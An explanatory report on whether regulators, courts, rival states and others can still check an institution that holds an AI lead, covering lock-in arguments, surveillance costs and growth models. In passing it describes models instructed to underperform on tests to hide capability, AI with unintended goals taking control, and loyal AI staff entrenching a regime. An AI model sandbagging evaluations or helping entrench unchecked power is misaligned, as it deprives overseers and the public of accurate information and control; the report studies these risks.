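# Whether outside actors can still check an institution that holds an AI lead

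## What an AI lead is and what an outside check has to do

An AI lead, or capability lead, is how far one company, government or army is ahead of everyone else in its artificial intelligence (AI) systems and its capacity to run them. Technological leads are common, and most fade. While they last, regulators, courts, competitors and rival states can usually limit whoever holds them. Some researchers think a large enough AI lead could be an exception, because the leader could use its AI to extend the lead and stop depending on the people through whom outsiders have influence. Others doubt this. The disagreement matters most to anyone who plans to wait before acting, because waiting is safe only if the checks that work today will still work later.

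The organisations at issue are AI-enabled institutions, meaning states, companies or other bodies in which AI systems rather than people do most of the essential work. Institutions can be AI-enabled to different degrees, and one could become so a part at a time. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how small groups might seize power, describes an AI company that replaces its senior engineers, a military that buys robots in place of soldiers, and a president who automates the executive branch.

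An outside actor is anyone, wherever located, who might limit such an institution and whom the institution does not control. A parliament in the same capital is an outside actor as long as it can refuse the institution's demands. Arguably, an auditor on another continent hardly counts if it can examine the institution's AI only with tools that the institution supplies.

### Compute, weights, training and running

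Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers against very large amounts of data until the model performs well. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for running AI on local devices, describes training as a one-time computation that takes weeks to months on tens of thousands of high-end chips. The finished numbers, called the model weights, form a file that whoever holds it can copy like any other. Running the model, called inference, is a separate computation that recurs with every question a user asks and every task the model performs. Training and inference both take compute, meaning the specialised chips and the calculation they perform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, also counts the software and infrastructure around the chips as part of compute.

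Training a leading AI model takes far more hardware than running it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, estimates that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs, the usual AI chips) to train, but that a single cluster of a few GPUs can then run it. The weights of the top openly published models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A copy of the finished model could therefore be harder for an outsider to find than a training run, since it could fit in a cupboard while the training run needs a site the size of a large industrial plant.

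A few chips can run only a few copies of an AI, so a leader that wants millions of copies working at once, as a substitute for a workforce, still needs a great deal of compute. Chips therefore remain important after training ends, and "lead" can mean several different things. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes the quality of an actor's AI, how much its economy uses that AI, and the hardware available to run it. An actor can be ahead on one of these and behind on another.

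### When a lead is more than a head start

Sytsma calls an initial lead that will erode over time a first-mover advantage. A blog post about the RAND report, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, mentions two historical examples that imitation eroded, Britain's monopoly of machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that appeared to match leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. According to the post, however, a follower that catches up in capability has not necessarily caught up economically.

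Three stronger terms describe leads, or the results of leads, that are more durable. People often mistakenly use them interchangeably.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in 2014 as a superiority in technology and other assets great enough to allow "complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, defines it instead as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes across all levers of power and to sustain that position indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will make this possible, because the leader would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack, including a nuclear one, to a level it could accept, and several demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once. But they also point out that a rival state may act on its fear of such an advantage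 even if the fear is unfounded.

Sytsma uses "decisive economic advantage" to mean a lead that reinforces itself through the economy. Gaps in productivity and income widen, the leader's constraints loosen, and the follower's tighten, until none of the follower's feasible policies can restore the balance in time. The definition assumes no large shock from outside the economy, such as a war. It covers a leader that is able to dominate, whether or not it intends to. A country that has fallen behind in this way might still have nuclear weapons, so the leader's economic advantage need not be a strategic one.

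Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines an important feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given moment if there was notable uncertainty about it before that moment and far fewer live possibilities afterward. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.) Lock-in does not require a dominant actor. Human extinction would qualify, and so would a scatter of space colonies that could never again coordinate. The philosopher Toby Ord's older definition is that key aspects of the future have become almost impossible to change. The paper avoids this definition because it requires specifying who would be doing the changing. That is less of a drawback for a study of outside checks, where the dispute is about who could still change things. The paper concludes that AGI would make it feasible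 to build institutions that last for millions of years, provided they start with uncontested military and economic dominance.

### Who is ahead, and who is left outside

Discussions of AI dominance often conflate a company that is ahead, a country that is ahead, and a country and company that act together, even though the outsiders are different in each case.

A company that is ahead of its competitors but still operates under a government faces the longest list of potential checks: regulators, courts and the legislature at home, competing developers, chip suppliers and cloud providers, large customers, and foreign governments. The home government has legal authority and, ultimately, the police to enforce it, but it may lack the technical knowledge to use these powers well. Competitors can help because they have the expertise to recognise malpractice and a motive to expose it.

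No authority stands above a state that is ahead of other states. Its own courts, legislature and voters may still restrain it, to the extent that the executive does not control them. The other outsiders are rival states and foreign suppliers, whose leverage depends on their position in the supply chain. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman distinguish two powers of a state at the hub of a global network. It can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) or watch what passes through (the panopticon effect). *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on supply-chain chokepoints, attributes the upstream version of this power to countries with a near-monopoly over refining, which use it through export licences. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) applies the same idea to the most advanced AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud services that deliver them. This means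 the hub state may also be the leading state, in which case it holds the chokepoint and can use it against everyone else.

The hardest case is a company and a state acting as one, whether through a formal national project or through ties so close that neither restrains the other, because the regulator is then part of what needs checking. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) argues that merging the Western projects would remove competitors who might expose wrongdoing and leave fewer independent centres of power. A merged project could have internal checks, but they would be easier to abandon because they would depend on policy rather than the need to survive competition. The essay concludes that centralisation is probably bad on balance, though it stresses how uncertain this is. The remaining outside actors are rival states, foreign suppliers, and any domestic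 court or legislature that has kept its independence.

Patell and Guest give three reasons for treating American companies' AI as relevant to American state power. First, the government can buy it, and the Pentagon has already made awards, with a ceiling of $200 million, to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Second, the ties between the companies and the government may grow closer. Third, foreign governments may believe the ties are close even if they are not. Chinese military researchers, for example, treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind, as an extension of American state capability. A government can therefore face retaliation for an AI lead it does not control.

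A lead can also exist inside an institution. Forethought's coup report describes executives or officials who keep the strongest systems to themselves, so that most of the organisation's staff are nearly as far behind as the public. Those employees might count as outsiders too, if they can still refuse an order.

### What an intervention is for

"Stopping" a leader can mean at least four things: ending a particular use of its AI, slowing the growth of its capabilities, closing the gap between the leader and others, or reversing a position it has already gained. An action can achieve one of these goals without helping the others, or even set them back.

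If a court bans a police force from using a model for mass surveillance and the police obey, that use ends. But the developer still has the weights, the chips and the research staff, and will release its next model on schedule.

Denying the leader new chips is meant to slow its growth. It can make the next training run smaller and limit how many copies of its AI the leader runs, but it does little about a dangerous use that needs only a few chips the leader already owns. Slower growth also does not necessarily shrink the lead. If a leader is twelve months ahead and outsiders halve its pace for a year while the follower continues at full speed, the leader makes six months' progress, the follower makes twelve, and the lead shrinks to six months. If the same chip shortage also halves the follower's pace, the lead does not change, and the follower needs two years to cover it instead of one.

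Copying has the opposite effect. A follower that obtains the leader's weights immediately matches that model's quality, but the leader may still have a hundred times as many chips to run it on, so the gap in deployment and hardware is as wide as before. There are also now two actors who could put the model to a dangerous use. The spread of powerful models may therefore appeal to someone who fears one dominant actor, but it will not appeal to someone who fears what the models can do. Barnett, who has the second fear, thinks that public release of a catastrophically dangerous model would make restraint nearly impossible.

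Reversal is the most demanding task for an outside check, because it means taking away what the lead has already produced, such as market share, weapons, political office or the knowledge of how to build the next system. Even deleting a model is hard to do convincingly. Developers routinely make many copies of the weights during training and save many intermediate versions, so an outsider cannot be sure that every copy is gone. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. He also rates obstacles to government restraint by how easily anyone could undo them: the political influence of AI companies is reversible, the wide dispersal of chips is difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress or the creation of a dangerous model is almost impossible to reverse. These ratings are judgements and concern restraint on AI in general more than any single leader, but they suggest that a leader's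 political position may be easier to take away than its knowledge.

### Four conditions that every intervention must meet

Whatever the aim, someone must notice that there is something to act on, have the authority or the means to act, act before the leader adapts, and bear any losses that result. Ikle (1960) made a similar point about arms control. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, he argued that the risk of detection will not deter a state from cheating unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. He wrote in *Foreign Affairs* the following year that "detecting violations is not enough," in a passage that *The Foreign Service Journal* (2009) reprinted.

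Noticing an AI lead is difficult because developers have commercial reasons to keep information to themselves. Barnett warns that without better visibility, a company could train and release a dangerous model before any official knew it existed. Forethought's coup report raises a worse possibility, that a leading institution could hide how far ahead it is by instructing its models to underperform on tests.

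The legal authority to check an institution and the practical means to do it often belong to different actors. A regulator may have the power to issue an order but no way to tell whether the company has complied, while a rival state may be able to sabotage a data centre but have no legal right to. Legal authority can also depend on the wrong measure. *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI at the point of use, compares existing laws that set compute thresholds, including the European Union's AI Act, and finds that all of them base duties on the compute used to train a model and none on the compute used to run it. But developers can use less compute in training if they use more in running the model. In the paper's illustration, a capability that would take 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations of training might take only 10<sup>24</sup> if the model does more work each time it runs,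 so a regulator using the larger figure as its threshold would miss it.

An outside check also has to be fast enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, consider what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade while human institutions kept their usual schedules. One of their examples is the American drug regulator's key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine, which took place almost a month after the trial results, possibly in part because the agency had to give 15 days' public notice. Such delays are tolerable when the thing under review doesn't change in the meantime, but a leader that expects an intervention can use the time to stockpile chips, copy its weights to other sites, or lobby. Sytsma's simulations also suggest that acting early matters, because a follower's efforts achieve much more while the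 economic gap is small.

The last condition is that intervening must not do too much harm, and much of that harm falls on whoever intervenes. If inspectors cannot trust any subtler way of monitoring chips, Barnett's fallback is to switch the chips off and let rival states confirm that they have no power. This also ends every useful service that ran on them. The more an economy relies on those services, the fewer governments will be willing to shut them down. Using force does other kinds of harm, and a threat to use it won't deter anyone if nobody expects the government to follow through.

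An outside check fails if any one of the four conditions is not met. If each had an 80% chance of being met, independently of the others, all four would hold only about 41% of the time (0.8<sup>4</sup>). In practice they are not independent. An outsider who notices late also has less time and probably has to give up more to act. One who moves early has time but weak evidence, and may lack the authority or public support that better evidence would bring. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma", in which early action risks entrenching measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. Barnett favors acting early, arguing that nobody can currently say where the point of no return lies and that governments may learn of it only after they have passed it.

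## Why AI may remove the weaknesses outsiders have exploited

Regimes that once looked permanent have fallen for a fairly small number of reasons, such as foreign invasion, the old age of their leaders, and the loss of their own soldiers' support. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove most of these reasons. They write mainly about what would be technically feasible and only briefly about whether anyone would want to use AGI this way. If they are right, outsiders may wait in vain for an AI-enabled institution to weaken with age as earlier institutions did.

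### Why regimes have fallen

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman group past causes of instability under foreign intervention, ageing and death, new technology, and internal rebellion. They don't claim the list is complete.

Foreign intervention is the most obvious outside check on an institution. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, until Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Outsiders can also change a country without conquering it. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then took them up again after an American fleet visited in 1853, presumably because it feared a conflict with better-armed foreigners.

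Ageing matters because a dead leader's successor may want something different. In democracies, new generations of voters have a similar effect. The size of this effect is unclear. The three authors cite an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age. This may be because most dictators lose power in some other way first. If so, ending ageing would extend their rule much more once those other causes were also removed.

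New technology can change which values succeed. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism.

Internal rebellion takes two forms. In one, people the regime needs, such as soldiers or security forces, launch a coup or stand aside while others do. In the other, rebels win even though the regime's supporters stay loyal, which requires the rebels to be nearly as strong as the regime.

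For the Soviet and Chinese cases, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rely on the economist Bryan Caplan, who wrote the chapter on totalitarianism in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Caplan mostly concludes that totalitarian regimes could have lasted much longer than they did. Hitler faced no serious internal opposition once he was dictator. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their rule was very secure while they were starving millions of people. In Econlib's *The Idea Trap*, Caplan adds that living standards in the Communist countries had never been better than when the Soviet reforms of the 1980s began. Poverty alone therefore can't explain the collapse.

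Caplan's explanation is that new leaders were no longer willing to accept the sacrifices the old policies required. Senior officials were especially likely to travel abroad, where they saw that people were richer and happier, so they lost faith in their own system. A regime can prevent this in its future leaders by cutting itself off, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But then it can't borrow foreign ideas, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbours can remove it at little risk. Caplan calls this the totalitarian dilemma. He had few cases to work from, and he counts the collapse of the Soviet bloc as basically one.

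### How AI could remove each weakness

An institution that wants to keep its original aims needs an accurate record of them. Writing is a poor record because nobody can ask a dead author about a situation the author never imagined. With AGI, the founders could instead leave behind an AI that had discussed many difficult cases with them and could judge new ones as they would have. If whole-brain emulation (running a digital copy of a human brain) became possible, they could leave copies of themselves. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, to explain the American constitution.

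Digital error correction would keep the record intact. The simplest method is to store several copies, compare them regularly, and correct any copy that disagrees with the majority. Suppose a given digit has a 1% chance of changing in each copy between checks, independently of the other copies. With three copies, the majority will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000. With five, it will be wrong about once in 100,000, and each further pair of copies cuts the risk by a factor of roughly 30. If the copies are in different places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate effort can destroy them all.

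Even with a perfect record, the institution needs loyal staff to follow it. AI systems could do all its essential work, including that of the army and the police. They would not age, and the institution could examine them more closely than anyone can examine a person. It could run copies through thousands of simulated crises, inspect their internal computations, and regularly return them to an earlier state that it trusts. Before an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently, and see whether they agree. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had trained an AI to imitate his personality and filled the Politburo (the Soviet leadership committee), the police and the army with copies. In that case, no successor with doubts could have taken over from him, and no officer would have refused an order.

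This would be a serious loss to outside actors, because much of their influence on an institution depends on the people inside it. Foreign governments hope that officials will lose faith, courts need officers who will carry out their rulings, and regulators learn a great deal from whistleblowers. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that once AI does the essential work, people can no longer harm the institution just by refusing to help. They would have to do something actively harmful, which is easier to detect. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho makes a related argument about whole societies in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025). He argues that elites have always depended on other people's labour, and that AI combined with robots could end that dependence, along with the elites' reasons to support public education and democratic institutions. He considers this outcome unlikely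 but catastrophic.

New technology is less of a threat to an institution that is already far ahead. A small advantage can decide a contest between equals, but it probably won't let a powerless group defeat a coalition with as many loyal AI systems as it wants.

Loyal staff don't stop a stronger foreign army from invading. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman deal with this weakness by assuming a highly unified world, for example under a world government. They claim only that such a government would be feasible if a large enough part of the world wanted it. AI could solve the problems of succession and disloyalty directly, but their argument assumes the political unity that would remove foreign rivals.

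### What it would cost to watch everyone

A dominant institution would also have to deal with people who are not loyal to it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman consider an extreme solution, in which the institution assigns each person a loyal AI that watches them all the time. In 2022, renting eight A100s (Nvidia AI chips) cost about $10 an hour. Together they perform between 10<sup>15</sup> and 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second, which is probably at least as many as a human brain. At that price, one watcher would cost roughly $10 an hour, if someone had already built an AGI that could run on those chips.

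At $10 an hour, watching one person around the clock for a year costs about $88,000. Watching 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, or around seven times world output in 2022. It would also take 64 billion chips, but the existing supply could run at most a few million such systems.

The three authors expect the price to fall a long way. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade. At the slow end of that range, the annual bill would still be about $117 trillion after ten years, which is more than the world's output in 2022, and would take two decades to fall to $19 trillion. At the fast end, it would be about $2.3 trillion after ten years, or roughly 2% of that output. The authors acknowledge that present chip designs are approaching physical limits, but they think AGI could speed up technological progress and make the world much richer.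 They also expect AI systems to far outnumber people. If there were 100 AI systems for every person, assigning one to watch each person would take up 1% of them.

These figures cover only computation. They leave out the cameras and microphones, and the police or robots needed to act on what the watchers notice. The calculation also applies only to people within the institution's reach, and a rival state would presumably not let the watchers in.

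An institution would probably need far less than constant surveillance. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it might be enough to stop others from acquiring weapons of mass destruction or comparable military strength, and from founding independent colonies in space. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a single hack might do worldwide damage if power is very centralised. They also think other AI systems would be difficult to monitor, because a loyal AI may not understand what a more capable, disloyal one is doing. The institution might therefore have to prohibit any AI more capable than its own. MacAskill thinks a dictatorship could eventually do without surveillance by designing its future citizens to approve of its rule.

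### What the argument assumes

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman divide their main claim into three assertions, all of which assume that AGI is available:

1. People will be able to store even very detailed and subtle accounts of what an institution values and aims at, and keep them for the distant future with no loss of information.
2. Given sufficient investment, it will be feasible to develop AGI-based institutions that, with high probability, pursue any such values competently and faithfully "until an external source stops them", or until the values themselves imply that they should stop.
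3. If a large majority of the world's powers, economic and military, agreed to create such an institution and gave it the power to defend itself against external threats, it could pursue its agenda for at least millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

The claim about preserving values requires only AGI. The claim about faithful institutions also requires investment, and it allows for outside checks, since a rival state could be the external source that stops the institution. Only the claim about millions of years rules out outside checks, because it assumes that most powerful outsiders have already agreed to the arrangement. A company or country that is ahead of rivals who have not agreed does not meet this condition.

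The paper's definition of a dominant institution rests on a similar assumption. Such an institution has uncontested military and economic dominance, can produce any number of reliably loyal AI systems, and tries to keep its power for as long as possible. The paper argues that nobody on Earth could overthrow it, but assumes this dominance rather than showing that an AI lead would produce it. A lead may or may not grow, and a country that is far behind may still have nuclear weapons.

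MacAskill relaxes the assumption somewhat. He thinks a single country could use AI to entrench its regime at home, and that this could last indefinitely if the country later came to dominate the world or kept a stable share of world power. A regime might also entrench itself gradually, first investing enough to be secure for a few decades, then using those decades to make itself secure for centuries. In *Bootstrapping to viatopia* (2025), MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Outsiders waiting for an obvious moment to intervene might never see one.

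### Would the AI staff stay loyal?

The argument depends on the AI systems being loyal, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less sure about this. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its developers intend (the alignment problem). They suspect that researchers could solve this problem with enough time and effort, but they expect AI with unintended goals to end up in control if companies keep building more capable systems without a solution. Outsiders would not regain their influence in that case. A middle case also seems possible, in which an institution distrusts its AI enough to keep people in the important posts and so keeps some of the old weaknesses.

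Even an AI that starts out loyal could change. It has to learn about the world to be useful, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be, learning may alter them. Error correction only protects stored data from damage, so it doesn't stop an AI from reasoning correctly from new information to a new goal. Frequent resets help, but an AI that keeps forgetting what it has learned can't do complicated work for long.

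The authors' answer is to have experienced systems do the work while less experienced copies supervise them and large groups vote on difficult questions. Voting removes random errors but is much less useful against a flaw that every copy shares, since a bad argument that exploits the flaw could persuade all of them at once. For such cases, the authors suggest that a very cautious institution could refuse to consider dangerous arguments, or even stop philosophical and technological progress altogether. But an institution that stops learning while it has rivals will fall behind them, which is Caplan's dilemma again, so stagnation is safe only for an institution that is already dominant.

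Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman call their arguments about preserving information and preventing disruption solid. They are somewhat less certain that an institution could keep its AI faithful, because they can't rule out every possible source of drift, but they think it more likely than not that the institution could practically eliminate the internal sources it wanted to. They are especially confident that an institution could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation. Outside actors would face a problem much sooner, since an institution that stayed loyal to its founders for even fifty years could outlast most plans for restraining it.

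The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, published on Overcoming Bias, he reviews MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which makes a similar argument, and objects that immortality doesn't produce stable values. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but it "consistently rots". These examples show that long life is not enough, but they are weaker evidence that values would change despite the resets and repeated testing that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman rely on. No club or nation has been able to use those methods on its members. Software rot is a better comparison, because programs often fail when the systems around them change, and an institution with rivals can't stop the world from changing.

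Hanson also argues that immortality doesn't lead to a takeover. He says that a world of many immortal competitors is easy to imagine, and that biologists until recently thought bacteria, which certainly compete, were immortal. The only takeover scenario he considers remotely adequate is a single AI improving so fast that it soon surpasses all of humanity combined, and he doubts this will happen. This objection is harder to answer from *AGI and Lock-in*, because the paper takes dominance as its starting point.

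### Rival societies as a check

Caplan would probably put less weight on surveillance than Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do. In his chapter on totalitarianism, he argues that better surveillance would make dissent easier to suppress but is unlikely to make a totalitarian regime last longer. Such regimes were already extremely stable as long as their leaders remained committed, and after Stalin the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. Secret sceptics who rose through the party were a greater danger than open dissent. Caplan therefore worried more about brain scans and genetic screening, which might identify sceptics, and about life extension, which might make successors unnecessary. By his reasoning, loyal AI staff could also help such a regime last, since they would replace many of the officials who might become sceptics.

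Among political dangers, he worried most about world government, because it would leave officials no freer society to compare with their own. He gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. He admits that these numbers involve guesswork, and they are not about AI, but the 250-fold difference between the last two shows how much he thinks depends on rival countries surviving.

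The comparison with life abroad might not have the same effect on an AI-enabled institution. Its human leaders might still envy that life, but the institution could test its AI staff for signs of doubt. If it led the world in AI, it might also be richer than its neighbours, so its leaders would have less to envy. Rivals could still threaten it militarily, and they would force it to keep learning and adapting, which is when its AI systems are most likely to drift from their original aims.

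This is a problem for anyone who wants a strong international authority to prevent one actor from dominating. Lerner, a law professor at George Mason University, argues that separate nation-states are less likely to threaten humanity's future than a global sovereign with modern technology. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* adds that people harmed by a world government could not escape by moving elsewhere. Hanson thinks a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations could itself cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are more hopeful about some kinds of stability. They suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except those that people endorse, such as democratic voting, and that some stability may be necessary to permanently rule out worse forms of lock-in.

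In correspondence with Caplan, Nick Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, but if it later became totalitarian, no outside world would be left to act as a safety valve. Bostrom also suggested, in *What is a Singleton?* (2006), that a country might use a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest of the world. Caplan thought this highly implausible because, with modern communications, the first country to make the breakthrough could not keep it to itself for long enough.

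## When a lead feeds on itself, and how much late intervention achieves

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman start with an institution that already dominates and leave open how it got that far ahead. Economic growth is one possible route. If a leader's economy grows faster as it gets larger, the leader could outgrow its rivals without attacking anyone, and the gap would widen every year its rivals waited. Tom Davidson makes the general argument in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). In the RAND report on decisive economic advantage, Sytsma models a similar process mathematically to test what a follower can still achieve once it is well behind.

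### Growth that speeds up

When two economies both grow at 3% a year, the larger one stays ahead by the same ratio. Davidson thinks AGI could end this pattern, because a country could spend its output on more AI systems and robots, which would do more work and produce more output. Growth would then speed up as the economy expanded. He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y<sub>0</sub> / (1 − kY<sub>0</sub>t)

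where Y<sub>0</sub> is a country's starting output, Y(t) is its output after t years, and k is a constant. Under this equation, an economy's growth rate at any moment is k times its current output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast.

Suppose the leader starts with an output of 100 and the follower with 50, and k is 0.0003. The leader then initially grows at 3% a year and the follower at 1.5%.

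| Years | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| 20 | 250 | 71 | 3.5 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 91 | 11 |
| 33 | 10,000 | 99 | 101 |

The follower is on the same path as the leader and stays about 33 years behind. The ratio between them widens because the leader grows by more and more over 33 years. Davidson gives a similar example in which the leader is 50% larger and both economies start at today's growth rate of 3%, which puts the follower 14 years behind. If output eventually doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader is 128 times larger.

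Taken literally, the equation gives the leader infinite output soon after year 33, so growth would have to slow before then, and a follower that kept growing could eventually catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader might prevent this by claiming unowned resources, especially solar energy in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that claimed 90% of this energy could keep its share even after technology stopped improving.

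Most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much, as Davidson acknowledges. The main reason for doubt is that new ideas take more and more research to find. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, examine whether automated research could overcome this. They identify two feedback loops, in which progress in one field of research helps other fields and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere produced a singularity (growth without limit, in the equations) within six years. The result supports Davidson's premise that growth could accelerate, but it does not show that one country would keep the gains to itself.

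### Trade and copying

The equation treats each country as growing entirely from its own resources. But countries trade, and Davidson argues that the largest trading bloc, rather than the largest country, would then grow fastest. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could outgrow it if those countries traded with one another. To outgrow everyone else, a leader would therefore need more than half of world output, alone or with its allies.

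Davidson thinks this is plausible for the United States. Britain's share of world output rose from 1% to 8% between 1500 and 1900. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would go from 25% to about 70%. The comparison is loose because Britain's rise took four centuries. But the United States and its allies already produce just over half of world output, so a bloc would not need such a rise.

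A leader that stopped trading would also harm its own economy. No country can make everything it needs, and the supply chain for advanced chips is especially hard to reproduce. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. If output then doubled every year, the leader would make up the loss in less than two years. It could also separate from the others gradually, without its output ever falling.

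Davidson is least certain whether the leader could stop others from copying its technology. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for long periods of the twentieth century, partly because adopting a technology is easier than inventing it. To prevent copying, the leader's government would have to guard against spies and hackers, keep chips and robots away from foreigners who might take them apart, and forbid its own companies to make profitable sales. The companies would presumably object, because AI is worth most in combination with workers, factories and raw materials, and most of these are abroad. For example, American AI might direct the manufacture of a new kind of robot in Germany, but people there could then study the factory and the robots.

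He tentatively concludes that the country leading in AI could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to block copying. He can imagine an American-led bloc doing this to outgrow authoritarian states, or a small group doing it after seizing power in the United States. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would respond with force.

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued from historical cases that a leader could gain a decisive advantage even if AI improved gradually. Unlike Davidson, he thinks copying would be too slow to prevent this, because spies, leakers and reverse engineers work at human speed. If AI made the leader's research a hundred times faster, a product that took rivals six months to copy would be the equivalent of fifty years out of date at today's pace of progress.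 Spying might also become harder once AI systems did the research, because fewer people would know anything worth leaking.

Much of this disagreement depends on what AI the followers have. If they have nothing close to the leader's, Kokotajlo's argument is strong. If they can rent the leader's AI, or have systems of their own that are nearly as good, copying should speed up too, and they have the advantage of a finished product to study. A leader with several competing AI companies would probably find it harder to deny followers this help than a leader with only one.

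Davidson considers it unlikely but "strikingly plausible" that a single company could outgrow everyone else. The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI, and then more than half of the world's physical capital (factories, machines and buildings), before a competitor caught up. The world's stock is worth about $400 trillion. If the company started with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month to pass $400 trillion, ending at $512 trillion. Davidson expects physical capital to take about a year to double just after AGI arrives, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion. He later became less sceptical, because AI might improve a great deal before the nine months began. Even so, the company's government would have strong national security reasons to intervene.

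### Two blocs and three gaps

Sytsma's model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in technology, deployment (how much work AI does) and hardware. These are the three kinds of lead that the RAND report distinguishes. Together with ordinary capital, these three gaps determine the income gap. The model measures every gap as a logarithm, so 0 means the two sides are equal, 0.7 means one side has twice as much, 1.6 means five times as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

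In each simulation the leader gets a head start of 3 to 24 months, which then fades. What happens next depends on how each gap changes by itself and how the gaps affect one another, with six numbers mattering most.

| Symbol | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λ<sub>x</sub> | How fast the technology gap grows (if positive) or shrinks (if negative) by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
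| λ<sub>z</sub> | How fast the deployment gap shrinks by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ<sub>h</sub> | How fast the hardware gap shrinks by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much using AI more widely helps to improve it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better AI leads to wider use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much higher income leads to more hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The sign of λ<sub>x</sub> is especially important, and it reflects the disagreement between Davidson and Kokotajlo. A negative value means the follower copies technology faster than the leader can pull away. At −0.14, for instance, the technology gap would halve about every five years if nothing else affected it. A positive value means better AI speeds up the leader's own research enough to outweigh copying, which Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion.

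A lead can feed on itself even when λ<sub>x</sub> is negative. If hardware is plentiful, the gaps widen when

βρ > λ<sub>x</sub>λ<sub>z</sub>

The left side represents a loop, which Sytsma calls the development flywheel, in which wider use of AI improves the technology (β) and better technology leads to wider use (ρ). The right side represents the two forces that close the gaps: the follower copies technology (λ<sub>x</sub>) and starts using AI more widely itself (λ<sub>z</sub>). Both λs are negative, so their product is positive. In Sytsma's example, β and ρ are 0.9 and both λs are −0.2, so the left side is 0.81 and the right side is only 0.04.

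A leader in this position would use AI more and more until it ran short of chips, data centres or electricity. Once hardware is scarce, the condition (if investment responds quickly) becomes

βμ > λ<sub>x</sub>(λ<sub>h</sub> + μ)

In the loop, higher income now pays for more hardware (μ), the leader runs more AI on it, and the experience improves the technology (β), which raises income again. On the right, copying still closes the technology gap and the follower still builds its own hardware (λ<sub>h</sub>). The symbol μ also appears on this side because extra hardware raises the leader's income directly, which pays for some of the hardware needed to stay ahead. A shortage of hardware can protect the leader if the leader can afford to build more and the follower cannot.

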